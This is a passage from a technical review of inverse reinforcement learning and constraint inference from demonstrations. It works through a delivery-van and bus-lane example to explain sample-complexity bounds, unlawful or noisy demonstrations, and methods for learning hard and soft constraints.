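- The demonstrator is noisily rational within the rules, so it visits every state outside the tube with some probability and never visits a state inside it.
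- The best possible classifier for telling the two apart gives each state the score ln(ρ_learner(s)/ρ_demonstrator(s)), where ρ is the share of time that each spends there.

The score is infinite exactly where the demonstrator's share is zero and the learner's is not. This region is the tube, so the learner forbids all of it.

The theorem assumes a demonstrator who visits every safe state and a learner that can represent any constraint. With finite data, the learner will also forbid safe states that no demonstrator visited. Demonstrations of many tasks make the first assumption more realistic because they cover more of the safe states.

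Scobee and Sastry's algorithm already has the same effect. When a ban leaves a state with no permitted action, the algorithm also forbids every action that leads there with certainty, and repeats this until nothing changes. In a world without randomness, the newly forbidden actions are those that lead to states of no return.

### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car described by its position and heading. The car had to travel between various points without entering a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could adjust its speed and rate of turn by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a sluggish version by up to 0.7. A disturbance of up to 0.6 affected both.

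For each version, the researchers collected about 200 demonstrations from policies with access to the obstacle's location and trained Kim and colleagues' multi-task method on them. Separately, they computed the true tubes with a standard numerical solver on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states.

The constraint learned from the agile car covered little more than the obstacle, while the one learned from the sluggish car was visibly larger. Each resembled the tube computed for that car, but not exactly. The researchers attribute the differences to parts of the map that the demonstrations hardly covered. The evidence comes from one obstacle and one simple vehicle, but it agrees with a proof that does not depend on either.

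It also explains why constraint learning methods appeared to recover the rule itself in earlier experiments. Researchers often test these methods on agile simulated robots that can stop or turn almost at once, so the robots' tubes are barely larger than the forbidden region.

### Giving one vehicle's constraint to another

A constraint learned from lorry drivers forbids a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second from being within 37.5 metres of the line. A van bound by it must begin braking more than 20 metres earlier than it needs to. If the van has to turn into a side street 25 metres before the line, it must slow down long before the turn for no legal reason. Qadri and colleagues show analytically that, in general, a constraint learned from a sluggish system makes an agile one avoid more states than the rule requires. In some cases, it may leave no permitted behaviour. They did not measure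 how much this reduces performance.

The opposite transfer is harmless. A constraint learned from a perfectly agile vehicle is just the forbidden region, and a lorry that plans with a correct model of its own brakes will slow down early enough to avoid it. This is consistent with the results of Malik and colleagues, who transferred a constraint learned from a four-legged robot to a version of the robot with two legs disabled.

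Qadri and colleagues also list the transfer from a moderately agile system to a sluggish one as over-restrictive, but this does not seem to follow from their assumptions. They assume that the sluggish system's tube contains the moderately agile one's. From any state outside its own tube, the sluggish vehicle can stay outside that tube indefinitely, and so it also stays outside the smaller one. The borrowed constraint therefore rules out nothing that the sluggish vehicle could safely do. In the braking example, a lorry that must avoid the van's 15-metre zone still has to begin braking at 37.5 metres, as it would have anyway.

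For a legal rule, the harm from over-restriction depends on how people use the constraint. A van that plans with the lorry's constraint stays lawful but loses time. An enforcement system using it to detect offences would accuse van drivers of breaking a rule that does not exist. The tube itself is also useful, because a system that must prevent violations needs to act before they become inevitable. Computing the tube directly requires already knowing the forbidden region.

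As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. This keeps the states that the law itself forbids, which are in every vehicle's tube, and removes those from which a lorry cannot stop in time but a van can.

They have not tested this and leave it for future work. For the lorry and the van, the intersection is the van's 15-metre zone, because that zone lies entirely inside the lorry's. When one tube contains the other, the result can be no closer to the law than the constraint from the most agile demonstrator. Intersecting helps more when the vehicles have different strengths, such as when one brakes well and another turns well.

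The intersection also corrects only one kind of error. If one learner wrongly forbids a safe street, the others correct it, but if one wrongly permits a closed street, the intersection permits it too, whatever the others found. Each additional vehicle brings the constraint closer to the law in the ideal case, but with imperfect learners it also adds another chance that the constraint will omit a real prohibition.

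## When there are few demonstrations

Learners make such mistakes partly because every log is finite. A log may contain too few trajectories for the observer to measure the driver's habits accurately. It may cover too few kinds of situation, so that some of the driver's preferences never affect a choice. It may also contain few occasions on which a rule mattered, in which case a law-abiding driver and a careless one produce almost the same record. Logging more of the same trips fixes the first problem but may not reduce the other two.

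### Few trajectories

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove how many demonstrations are enough when the observer knows the rules. The reward must be a weighted sum of d known features, each between −R and R, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For a permitted loss ε and a permitted chance of failure δ, their Theorem 5.1 sets the number of trajectories at

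N = (32R²/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

With R = 1, ε = 0.1, ten features and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 3,200 and the logarithm is 5.99, which gives about 19,200 trajectories. The theorem also sets their length at 42 steps for γ = 0.9.

With that much data, there is a 95% chance that the learned policy scores at most 0.1 below the driver under the driver's true reward and the original rules. The score is the average reward plus the entropy bonus, and the average reward lies between −1 and 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is correct, but for a noisily rational driver it does limit how far the learned policy can differ from the driver's. With these numbers, up to 22% of choices could differ. Reducing that to 5% would take 7.7 million trajectories by the same formula.

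The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. Over N independent trajectories, the average of a quantity between −R and R differs from its true mean by more than ε/4 with probability at most 2 exp(−Nε²/(32R²)). Multiplying this bound by d covers all d features, and setting the result equal to δ and solving gives N. The loss is then at most twice the error in the averages, plus a small allowance for cutting the trajectories short.

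In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on their grid with two restricted rectangles. They gave the learner 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trajectories of 10,000 steps each and repeated every run ten times. When the learner knew the restrictions, the error in its policy moved towards zero as the number of trajectories grew. When it ignored them, the error was large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that no candidate reward could reproduce the effect of the restrictions, and more data cannot correct such an error.

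The error in the learned reward depended more on the type of cap placed on the weights than on whether the learner knew the rules. Both methods came much closer to the true reward with a cap on the sum of absolute weights than with a cap on the sum of squares. The first cap favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, and the true reward was zero in 34 of the 36 cells. Both caps also matched the exact size of the true reward, which would be unknown for a real driver.

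The theorem gives a sufficient number of trips, but far fewer can be enough. Suppose the observer has removed the closed routes, so the driver chooses only between the side street, worth 1, and the main road, worth 0. With one feature, the formula gives about 11,800 trips, but a direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that 20 are enough for the same guarantee. The driver takes the side street on 73% of trips, and the van loses 0.1 or more only if the estimated share falls to about 52% or rises to about 91%.

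The gap is so wide because, near the best policy, the loss grows with the square of the error. Misestimating the side street's advantage by 0.2 gives a loss of about 0.004, and misestimating it by 0.4 gives a loss of about 0.016. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned and the demonstrated behaviour shrinks like 1/n for n demonstrations, whereas earlier theorems, including their own, had the loss shrinking like 1/√n. Cutting the divergence to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations, instead of the hundred times as many that a 1/√n rate would require.

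They also show that no method can estimate the weights at a better rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when the environment has no randomness and the true reward is among the candidates. Their setting has no known rules. A total ban should still fit it once the banned actions are deleted, but a soft cap, such as the permit for the fast street, does not.

Other lower bounds concern harder tasks. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who can query a simulator and who wants the whole set of rewards compatible with the demonstrator. For H steps, S states and A actions, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to

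(H³SA/ε²)(ln(1/δ) + S),

so doubling a large number of states roughly quadruples it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves a bound that also grows with S² for an observer who learns from suboptimal demonstrators as well. When the observer must estimate the transition probabilities from trajectories, the bound of Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, grows like S log S. Theorem 5.1 avoids any dependence on the number of states because the observer already knows the features and the town, and needs only good behaviour under the old rules.

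Much of this theory also assumes a perfect demonstrator. According to *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), seeing such a demonstrator act once in every state is enough to determine the optimal policy. With a noisily rational driver, the observer needs to see the same choice repeatedly. If the driver takes the side street on seven trips out of ten, the observer cannot yet be confident that the driver prefers it, since a driver with no preference would have a 17% chance of taking it at least seven times.

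### Few kinds of situation

Some preferences can't be inferred from a log of any length. Villin and colleagues measure the information in an environment by how much the demonstrator's best policy changes when the reward changes in a given way. If the policy changes a lot, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate that part of the reward, but if it doesn't change at all, no number of demonstrations is enough. Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, as does altering the reward of a place that the driver cannot reach. If every trip in the log took place by day, the observer can't infer how the driver would weigh residents' sleep against a quicker route at night.

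Weak reactions are more common than absent ones, and learning from them takes many demonstrations. If a driver ignores the signs and chooses among all four routes, about 90 trips are enough to estimate the side street's reward, relative to the bus lane's, to within 0.5 at 95% confidence. For the footpath, which this driver takes on 0.4% of trips, the same precision requires about 3,500 trips.

The observer may also miss a place. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* gives a simple bound on this risk.

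For each state that the driver ever visits, the 2025 paper calculates the probability that N independent trips all miss it, then adds up these probabilities. If there are S such states and a trip passes through the rarest with probability p, the chance of missing at least one is at most S(1 − p)ᴺ. With 1,000 states and p = 1/1,000, keeping that chance below 5% takes about 9,900 trips. The bound does not cover states that the driver never visits.

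Methods for inferring rules also have trouble with situations that the demonstrations don't cover. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), McPherson and colleagues tested their causal-entropy method on 100 demonstrations in a grid world with random transitions. The first few bans the method added greatly raised the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the fifth was still correct. The sixth was wrong because the remaining true bans lay outside the area the demonstrators had covered, and the method chose a spot on the edge of that area instead.

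### Few occasions on which a rule mattered

Suppose that a driver breaks a rule with probability p whenever the occasion arises, and that the occasions are independent. The chance of a clean record over N occasions is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest violation rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which is close to 3/N when N is large.

| Occasions, all without a violation | Violation rate still possible |
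|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Evidence about whether a driver follows a rule depends on how often the driver had a reason to break it, which can be rare even in a large log. If a driver made 10,000 trips and met a stopped school bus on four of them, the log has only four observations relevant to the rule against passing one. The other trips add little. These occasions may not be independent. One driver passing the same camera on 300 mornings is weaker evidence than 300 drivers on different streets.

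Situations covered by a specific law are often rare because they require several things to happen together. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a driver on one trip in 1,000, and on one such trip in 100 the only room to let it pass is in the closed bus lane. Whether the driver may enter the lane then depends on the local law. This combination occurs once in 100,000 trips, so a log of 10,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no example. Careful people also avoid difficult situations, such as driving past a school when the children leave, which makes examples even rarer. There are no demonstrations yet for a law that takes effect tomorrow.

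A rule that the designer states in advance does not depend on any of these frequencies. A planner programmed to exclude the bus lane from the available routes does so as reliably on the first trip as on the thousandth. The van still has to recognise when the rule applies. To give way to ambulances, it needs a detector for them, which may take many examples to train.

Those examples are easier to get than demonstrations because they can be recordings of ambulances from any source, and nobody in them has to be driving lawfully. But the table applies to the detector too, so a detector that recognises all 300 ambulances in a test could still miss one in a hundred. The van also has to choose among the actions that remain lawful, and a reward learned from ordinary trips may rank them badly in an emergency.

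### Keeping track of what the log leaves open

When the rules are unknown and there are few demonstrations, an observer can still record how uncertain each inferred rule is. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) took a Bayesian approach in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*. A Bayesian learner gives a probability to each possible set of bans instead of returning a single set. Liu and colleagues class the paper among the methods for logs that cover only part of the environment.

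Suppose a Bayesian observer starts by giving the bus lane and the footpath each a 50% chance of being closed. After the ten lawful trips by the side street and the main road, the probability of closure rises above 99.99% for the bus lane but only to 53% for the footpath. The greedy algorithm of *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* would leave the footpath open. The 53% probability indicates that the question is still undecided, and a designer can take that into account before sending the van to the house along the footpath.

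With so little evidence, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. An observer who knows that 95% of footpaths in the region are closed to vehicles would end up with a 96% probability that this one is closed.

Rankings can add evidence without more demonstrations. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort demonstrations into groups from better to worse, which also lets the method handle violations of different severity. They report more accurate constraints than earlier methods produced, and their method doesn't need to compute a new policy at every step.

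A designer may prefer a guarantee to a list of probabilities. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that takes a confidence level chosen by the user, such as 95%, and returns a constraint that, with that confidence, is at least as strict as the true one.

This guarantee alone is easy to satisfy, since a constraint that closes every street is at least as strict as any law. The method is useful because the user can also specify a level of performance. If there are too few demonstrations to meet both targets, the method reports this, and the user can collect more.

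### What caution costs

Inferring an unknown speed limit illustrates the trade-off between performance and compliance. Suppose the true limit is 50 km/h, and a lawful driver's speeds on a clear road are spread evenly between 30 and 50. The observer knows the lower bound of 30 but has to infer the limit.

A cautious observer sets the van's limit at the fastest speed in the log, which cannot be too high if the driver never speeds. However, the driver rarely reaches the limit exactly, so another observer corrects for this by taking the difference between the fastest speed and 30, dividing it by the number of trips, and adding the result to the fastest speed. That estimate is right on average.

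| Clear-road trips in the log | Cautious limit, on average | Chance that it is above 50 | Corrected limit, on average | Chance that it is above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 km/h | 0 | 50 km/h | 50% |
| 4 | 46 km/h | 0 | 50 km/h | 59% |
| 19 | 49 km/h | 0 | 50 km/h | 62% |

After four trips, the cautious van is 4 km/h slower than it needs to be. The other van is, on average, no slower than it needs to be, but its limit is unlawful more than half the time. Compromises between the two help little. With four trips, accepting a 5% chance of an unlawful limit makes the van only about 0.2 km/h faster than the cautious one, whereas fifteen more trips make the cautious van 3 km/h faster with no risk of an unlawful limit.

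Knowing how legislators write speed limits helps even more. If limits come in multiples of ten, a single lawful trip at 46 km/h rules out limits of 40 or lower. The strictest limit left is 50, so the van can adopt it without losing any speed or taking any risk.

A delivery van that uses only the streets where lawful drivers have been recorded will stay within the law, but it cannot deliver to anyone who lives on other streets. The evidence that a street is open comes from someone driving on it, so people in places that demonstrators seldom visit are the most likely to go without deliveries.

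### Asking for informative demonstrations

An observer who can request demonstrations can ask for the most useful ones. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) applies this idea to robots that have to avoid an unknown obstacle. A demonstrator who takes the shortest permitted path will often graze the obstacle, and the path's shape there reveals where the obstacle's edge is and which way it faces. Paths that stay well clear of the obstacle reveal much less.

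Their algorithm, GP-ACL, represents the unknown edge with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess for a function together with its uncertainty at every point. It works in rounds:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to the places where earlier demonstrations touched the edge.
2. Draw several possible obstacles from it.
3. On the edge of each possible obstacle, find the point where the model is least certain.
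4. Choose a start and a goal such that the shortest permitted path between them would probably graze that point.
5. Ask for demonstrations between those starts and goals, add them to the data, and return to step 1.

For comparison, Qiu and colleagues chose starts and goals at random. They then checked whether each learned constraint correctly separated free space from obstacles at thousands of sampled points.

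| Simulated system | Unknown obstacle | Accuracy, GP-ACL | Accuracy, random requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | First shape | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle | Second shape | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle | Third shape | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | Hourglass | 99.19% | 94.23% |

Even with accuracies this high, random requests left about seven times as many points misclassified as GP-ACL did for the quadcopter. In the unicycle tests, the errors that GP-ACL avoided were mostly near the edges of the obstacles. GP-ACL also worked better than random requests on a real robot arm, though Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for that test.

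An optimisation program that knew the true obstacle generated the simulated demonstrations, so the tests don't show how well the method works with human ones. The obstacles were also physical shapes rather than legal rules. The closest legal equivalent is to ask a lawful driver to deliver to the house on the footpath, where the driver would benefit from breaking the suspected rule.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) gives two algorithms for deciding where a learner should sample the environment, and proves how many samples are enough. The algorithms save simulator time, but they don't replace missing demonstrations.

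### Evidence from a partner's reactions

Other agents' behaviour can also show what a demonstrator is unable or not permitted to do. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies two simulated robots that carry an object together. One has a hidden limitation, such as a slow joint or a base that cannot move in some directions. A third robot watches the pair and must then take over from the unimpaired robot on a new task.

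The impaired robot's motion alone can be misleading, because its partner compensates and the object still arrives. The helper therefore considers every limitation on a list, which has 475 entries in the hardest setting. It estimates how probable both robots' actions would have been under each limitation, then uses these estimates to calculate each limitation's probability. The table gives the error in the hardest setting, where the robots are arms on mobile bases. The error ranges from 0, when the helper identifies the limitation exactly, to 1, when it gets every part wrong.

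| Demonstrations | Helper uses both robots' actions | Helper uses only the impaired robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.042 |

In this setting, most of the improvement comes from more demonstrations, and the partner's reactions make the largest proportional difference with eight demonstrations. With two arms on fixed bases, the reactions roughly halved the error at every number of demonstrations. In a simpler task with a rod on a flat surface, the reactions helped a great deal when there were one or two demonstrations and not at all when there were four or more.

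Accounting for the limitation made the helper more useful. With the mobile arms, it completed 63% of new tasks that had obstacles in the way, while a helper that ignored the limitation completed 26% and one that knew it exactly completed 70%. A program that copied the demonstrated actions completed none.

Ye and colleagues tested three limitations in each setting. They also assumed that the true limitation is on the list and that the helper knows the robots' goals, their dynamics and how they choose actions. Physical limits differ from norms because a robot cannot exceed a physical limit even when it would gain by doing so. In traffic, a similar inference might start from a car that crosses a junction without slowing down, which suggests that its driver expects others to give way. An observer would then have to work out whether that expectation comes from a priority rule, a local habit or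 the driver's impatience.

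## When demonstrations are noisy or break the law

Most methods for inferring rules assume that every demonstration is lawful, but real logs contain unlawful trips. Suppose a log shows the delivery driver in the closed bus lane on 5 of 100 trips. The driver may never have been there, because the GPS receiver was off by a few metres. The driver may have missed the sign, or may be a novice who saw it but didn't change lanes in time. Or the driver may have used the lane on purpose, perhaps because every courier in town does.

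Recording more trips averages out random errors in a vehicle's position, but not systematic ones. If the receiver wrongly places 5% of side-street trips in the bus lane, the recorded share of bus-lane trips approaches 5% as the log grows, even for a driver who never uses the lane. The observer needs test drives along a known route to correct this error.

A longer log of a driver's trips still contains occasional slips. They do little harm if the observer only wants to know the driver's favourite route, because the driver still takes that route most often. Poor skill and custom are worse, since they can change what the driver does most often. If a driver always brakes late, a longer log makes late braking look more and more like the driver's aim.

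Recording errors can look like reckless driving. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same thresholds to four traffic datasets. In Argoverse 2, recorded by sensors on moving cars, 11.7% of road users were recorded accelerating or braking harder than 6 metres per second squared (equivalent to going from 0 to 50 km/h in 2.3 seconds). In DeepUrban, recorded by drones, the figure was 0.00%. A third dataset, Lyft, contained speeds of almost 100 metres per second (360 km/h) and cars more than 3 metres over a solid line, which the researchers attributed to noise and incorrect outlines of the cars.

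### A price or a rule

Even with perfect recordings, an observer can read the same violations in two ways. Reduce the choice to the closed bus lane and the side street, with 5 trips on the first and 95 on the second. The noisily rational formula gives a reward gap of

r(bus lane) − r(side street) = ln(5/95) ≈ −2.94.

The gap covers everything that kept the driver out of the lane, including any respect for the law. It therefore acts as a penalty that the driver accepts whenever the benefit of using the lane outweighs it.

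In the other model, the rule is binding but the driver sometimes breaks it by accident. The driver always means to obey, but ends up in the lane on 5% of trips for reasons unrelated to the lane's value. Both models assign the log the same probability, so more trips of the same kind can't tell them apart.

Suppose a job with a tight deadline makes the bus lane worth 4 more than usual. The gap under the price model becomes 1.06, so the driver uses the lane on 74% of such trips. The rule model still predicts 5%.

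| Extra value of the bus lane | Violations, price model | Violations, rule with slips | Planner that maximises the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | Never violates |
| 1 | 13% | 5% | Never violates |
| 2 | 28% | 5% | Never violates |
| 3 | 51% | 5% | Always violates |
| 4 | 74% | 5% | Always violates |

Only the last column matters for the van. When the extra value is below 2.94, the planner obeys the law better than the driver did, and a test on ordinary jobs would show no violations. Above 2.94, it breaks the law on every trip, including the 26% of urgent trips on which even a driver willing to break the law for enough gain would have taken the side street.

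Varying the stakes quickly distinguishes the two models. Each urgent job that the driver completes by the side street is 3.7 times as likely under the rule model as under the price model, so three in a row favour the rule model by 50 to 1. A single urgent trip through the bus lane favours the price model by 15 to 1. The observer may not need to set up urgent jobs, because an existing log may record the deadlines. If all five violations fell on the five most urgent days, the driver always obeys on ordinary days and never on urgent ones, which the average violation rate of 5% does not show.

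The test can't be used to distinguish a slip from a faulty receiver, which would also produce a rate of 5% whatever the stakes. The distinction matters little here, because the van should stay out of the lane in either case.

Real slips may depend slightly on temptation. Suppose the driver sometimes forgets the rule and then chooses freely, and that the lane is privately worth 1 more than the side street. A free driver would use the lane 73% of the time, so forgetting on 6.8% of trips produces the observed 5% violation rate. That rate can't rise above 6.8%, however urgent the job is, because the driver has to forget the rule first. A rate that levels off as the stakes rise therefore suggests that the driver is following a rule, while one that keeps climbing suggests that the driver is weighing a penalty against the benefit of using the lane.

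### When one trip refutes a rule

A hard constraint fails in the opposite way. It gives any unlawful trip a probability of zero. If even one appears in the demonstrations, the observer must reject either the rule or that trip, and Scobee and Sastry's algorithm rejects the rule.

The simplest repair is to give violations a small probability instead of none. Suppose the observer knows the driver's private rewards, 2 for the bus lane and 1 for the side street. Without a rule, the driver would use the bus lane on 73% of trips. The log of 5 bus-lane trips and 95 side-street trips is therefore about 10⁴⁶ times as likely under a ban with a 5% chance of violation as under no ban. The exact chance of violation hardly matters, because at 0.1% the ratio is still about 10⁴⁰.

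If the observer fits the slip probability to the data without a limit, it can infer a ban that the driver usually breaks. Suppose the driver used the lane on 60 trips out of 100. A ban with 60% slips would still be about 56 times as likely as an open lane, only because 60% is below the 73% expected if the lane were open. Few people would call that a rule the driver is trying to follow. A cap on the slip probability prevents this conclusion, but the designer has to decide how high a slip rate still counts as ordinary carelessness.

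The slip model also assumes that violations are independent of one another and of the stakes. Neither assumption holds for customary violations, because they cluster at the places and times where everyone commits them.

### Filtering by the written law

If the rule is written down, the observer can instead delete the unlawful trips before learning. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend this filtering for recorded traffic. Their software sorts road users and scenes by the same thresholds, which removes sensor noise and bad driving together.

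An observer who deletes the five trips also has to remove the lane from the driver's options, which turns the problem into constrained IRL. Otherwise the missing trips will look like evidence that the driver dislikes the lane, as they did when bollards blocked it.

Filtering out every trip that contains a violation can discard most of the data. If a trip offers 20 occasions to break a rule and the driver has an independent 5% chance of breaking it on each, only 36% of trips are free of violations. Those trips are also unusual. On a road where most people speed when they can, the drivers who stay under the limit may be the ones stuck in traffic, and a van that learns from them may pick up habits suited to heavy traffic. Removing only the unlawful stretches keeps more data but leaves gaps where drivers find the rule hard to follow.

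A filter can only remove violations that are visible in the recording and that break a rule someone has written in a form a computer can check. It also removes justified exceptions, such as the trip on which the driver entered the lane to let an ambulance pass.

### Ranking the demonstrations

Between keeping a bad trip and deleting it, an observer can mark it as worse. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, describe earlier work that scores demonstrations against written rules and learns mainly from those with high scores. Brown and colleagues (2019) went further and learned the reward from the order of the demonstrations. Methods of this kind commonly assume that the probability of ranking trip A above trip B is

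exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

and look for the reward that makes the given rankings most likely.

Ranking demonstrations lets the learner outperform all of the demonstrators. Suppose the log contains three otherwise similar trips with six, four and two violations, and an inspector ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward that falls with every violation explains the ranking, and a planner that maximises it will commit no violations, even though every trip in the log has at least two.

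The learned reward depends on who ranks the trips and by what standard. A customer who ranks the same trips by arrival time might reverse the order. The learned reward also assigns a finite penalty to a violation, so a large enough bonus for speed can outweigh it, as in the bus-lane example.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out two more limits of ranked demonstrations. The theory guarantees better performance than the demonstrators under certain conditions, but not that the learner finds the rewards under which the ideal behaviour is optimal. Ranking also needs one demonstrator to be better than another, so it cannot help if one driver respects bus lanes but speeds, another keeps to the speed limit but uses bus lanes, and both are equally far from ideal.

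### Declaring how imperfect each driver is

The method that Kim and colleagues propose replaces the ranking with a number for each demonstrator. The designer declares that driver k falls short of the best possible behaviour by at most εₖ. A reward r is compatible with the driver's occupancy measure ρₖ if

max over ρ of Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) − Σ ρₖ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ εₖ.

The learner keeps the rewards that satisfy this inequality for every driver. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, which fixes their scale. The search is then a linear program, and it needs no formula for how drivers make mistakes.

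Adding a driver can shrink the set of compatible rewards but never enlarge it. If each declared shortfall is at least as large as the driver's true shortfall, the set always contains the rewards the designer is looking for. Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close the set gets to the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal. The first applies when some mixture of the drivers' behaviour is close to the ideal. The second applies when all the drivers are far from the ideal, as long as under each wrong reward at least one driver's shortfall is larger than declared.

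Many rewards usually remain, including the useless one that values everything equally. The learner therefore picks the reward that most favours the drivers' average behaviour over a baseline known to be worse, such as acting at random.

The two-route log shows how much the declared number matters. Suppose the side street has reward x and the bus lane has reward 1 − x, and the baseline chooses between the routes by coin toss.

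| Declared shortfall ε | Compatible rewards for the side street | Selected rewards (side street, bus lane) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 to 0.70 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 to 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 to 1 | 1, 0 |

An observer who assumes the driver is perfect must conclude that the two routes are equally good, because a perfect driver would use both only if they were. If the observer instead assumes a shortfall of 0.05, the five trips count as mistakes, and the learner selects the reward that most favours the side street.

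The designer gets no warning if the declared shortfall is wrong. Suppose the driver uses the bus lane on 60% of trips by custom, but the designer still declares a shortfall of 0.05. The compatible rewards for the side street then go up to only 0.54, which excludes the intended value of 1. The search still finds a compatible reward, because a reward that values everything equally passes any test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while watching how well the learned reward performs, which requires an independent way to judge performance.

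In their main experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid of 400 cells with 20 hidden shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last. In the other, each knew one shortcut that no other demonstrator knew. The researchers compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL and measured how far the best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, where 0 is ideal. The figures are averages over 20 random maps.

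| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible reward set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One shortcut each | Feasible reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to unlawful demonstrations. Maximum entropy fits the average traveller, who ignores nearly every shortcut, so adding more such travellers hardly helps. The other method improves with each added traveller because it only requires a reward under which none of them scores too poorly.

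A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that require five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The learned score preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators, up from 64% with one. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

These results suggest a way to learn from drivers who each break different rules. For example, a system could learn about bus lanes from a driver who respects them and about speed from one who keeps to the limit. The approach is much less promising when every driver breaks the same rule, because no demonstrator then shows the lawful alternative. Like ranking, it produces a reward rather than a ban, so a new bonus can still make a violation worthwhile.

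### Learning the price on purpose

The repairs so far treat violations as defects in the data. But Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, treat some violations as trade-offs between shared norms and a person's own aims, as when a driver breaks the speed limit in an emergency. They think a machine that works with people should model how people make these trade-offs. Such a machine could act as people do or point out where their decisions need improving.

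*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of learning soft constraints as penalties. In its method, MESC-IRL, the observer knows the reward without constraints and uses maximum-entropy IRL to learn the reward that explains the demonstrations. The penalty is the known reward minus the learned one, and training adjusts it by comparing feature averages, much as the later method of Baert and colleagues does. An occasional violation therefore lowers the penalty but doesn't remove the constraint.

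To compare penalties between environments, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty p into a number between 0 and 1,

ζ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p − σ)/σ)),

where σ reflects how widely the known and the learned rewards vary. They interpret ζ as the probability that the act is forbidden. The scale is somewhat arbitrary, because a penalty of zero gives 0.27 and a penalty of σ gives 0.5. It is safer to read ζ as a score than as a 27% chance that a harmless act is illegal.

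The 2021 and 2022 experiments used nine-by-nine grids. Each step carried a penalty of 4, or about 5.7 if diagonal, and breaking a constraint carried a penalty of 50. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 10. In most tests, one action in ten failed and sent the agent in a random direction. With hard constraints and a threshold of ζ ≥ 0.6, MESC-IRL inferred fewer false constraints than Scobee and Sastry's algorithm when there were few demonstrations, and about as many when there were more. With soft constraints, it almost never inferred a false one.

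The 2022 paper reports only these false positives, on the grounds that a missed constraint may lie where no sensible path goes. A 2021 workshop version by Glazier and colleagues had also included missed or underestimated constraints. The rate stayed between about 8% and 10% for up to 100 demonstrations, so more data barely reduced it.

Penalties learned for features can be reused on a new map. In 50 trials, the researchers learned penalties on one grid from 50 demonstrations, then rearranged the coloured cells, the forbidden cells, the start and the goal. A learner that began with the old penalties and received 50 new demonstrations learned faster and earned more reward than one that started from scratch.

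The 2021 paper also considers two ways for an agent to combine its goal with the constraints it has learned. Both start with one policy that ignores the constraints and one that respects them. The simpler method takes a weighted average of the two policies' action probabilities. The other uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which attention switches randomly between the goal and the constraints while preferences build up.

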